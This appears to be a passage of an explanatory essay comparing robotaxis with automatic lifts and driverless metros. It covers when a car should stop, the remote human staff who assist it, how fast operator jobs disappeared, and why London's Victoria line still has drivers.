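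For a robotaxi, *S* depends on where it is. In an invented example, stopping on a quiet street does a thousandth of the harm of a collision, and stopping in a fast lane does a tenth. The car should then stop on the quiet street when the chance of a collision exceeds one in 1,000, but in the fast lane only when it reaches one in ten. This is why a car has to understand its surroundings better than a lift does, and why companies still pay people to help when it can't decide. Metro control rooms have staff because a train stopped in a smoke-filled tunnel poses a similar problem.

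Like lifts, robotaxis have an emergency button and a voice link, so a passenger can ask the car to pull over and can talk to an employee. But while nearly everyone affected by a lift failure is inside the lift, a stalled robotaxi also affects people outside it. California's rules on telephone lines and technicians are mostly for the people outside.

The timelines are harder to compare. Automatic lifts had been available for about 50 years when New York began losing large numbers of lift operators, and the city then lost about 1,900 of those jobs a year until 1963. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in 2020. Safety data accumulates much faster for its cars than it did for lifts, because the company records every mile. But public trust may depend more on years of living with a machine than on miles driven. A driver with a car loan also needs time to find other work.

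These few cases can suggest causes but can't prove them. They are well-known disputes that left documents behind, and machines that lost their operators without a dispute are easy to overlook. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to say whether Lille's metro could run without drivers because it had platform doors, because its track was new or because it had no existing drivers to object.

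Trains on London's Victoria line still have a driver in the cab, even though they have run automatically between stations since the line opened in 1968 and travel almost entirely in tunnels. The line has no platform doors, which are expensive to fit in old stations, and unions strongly oppose driverless trains.
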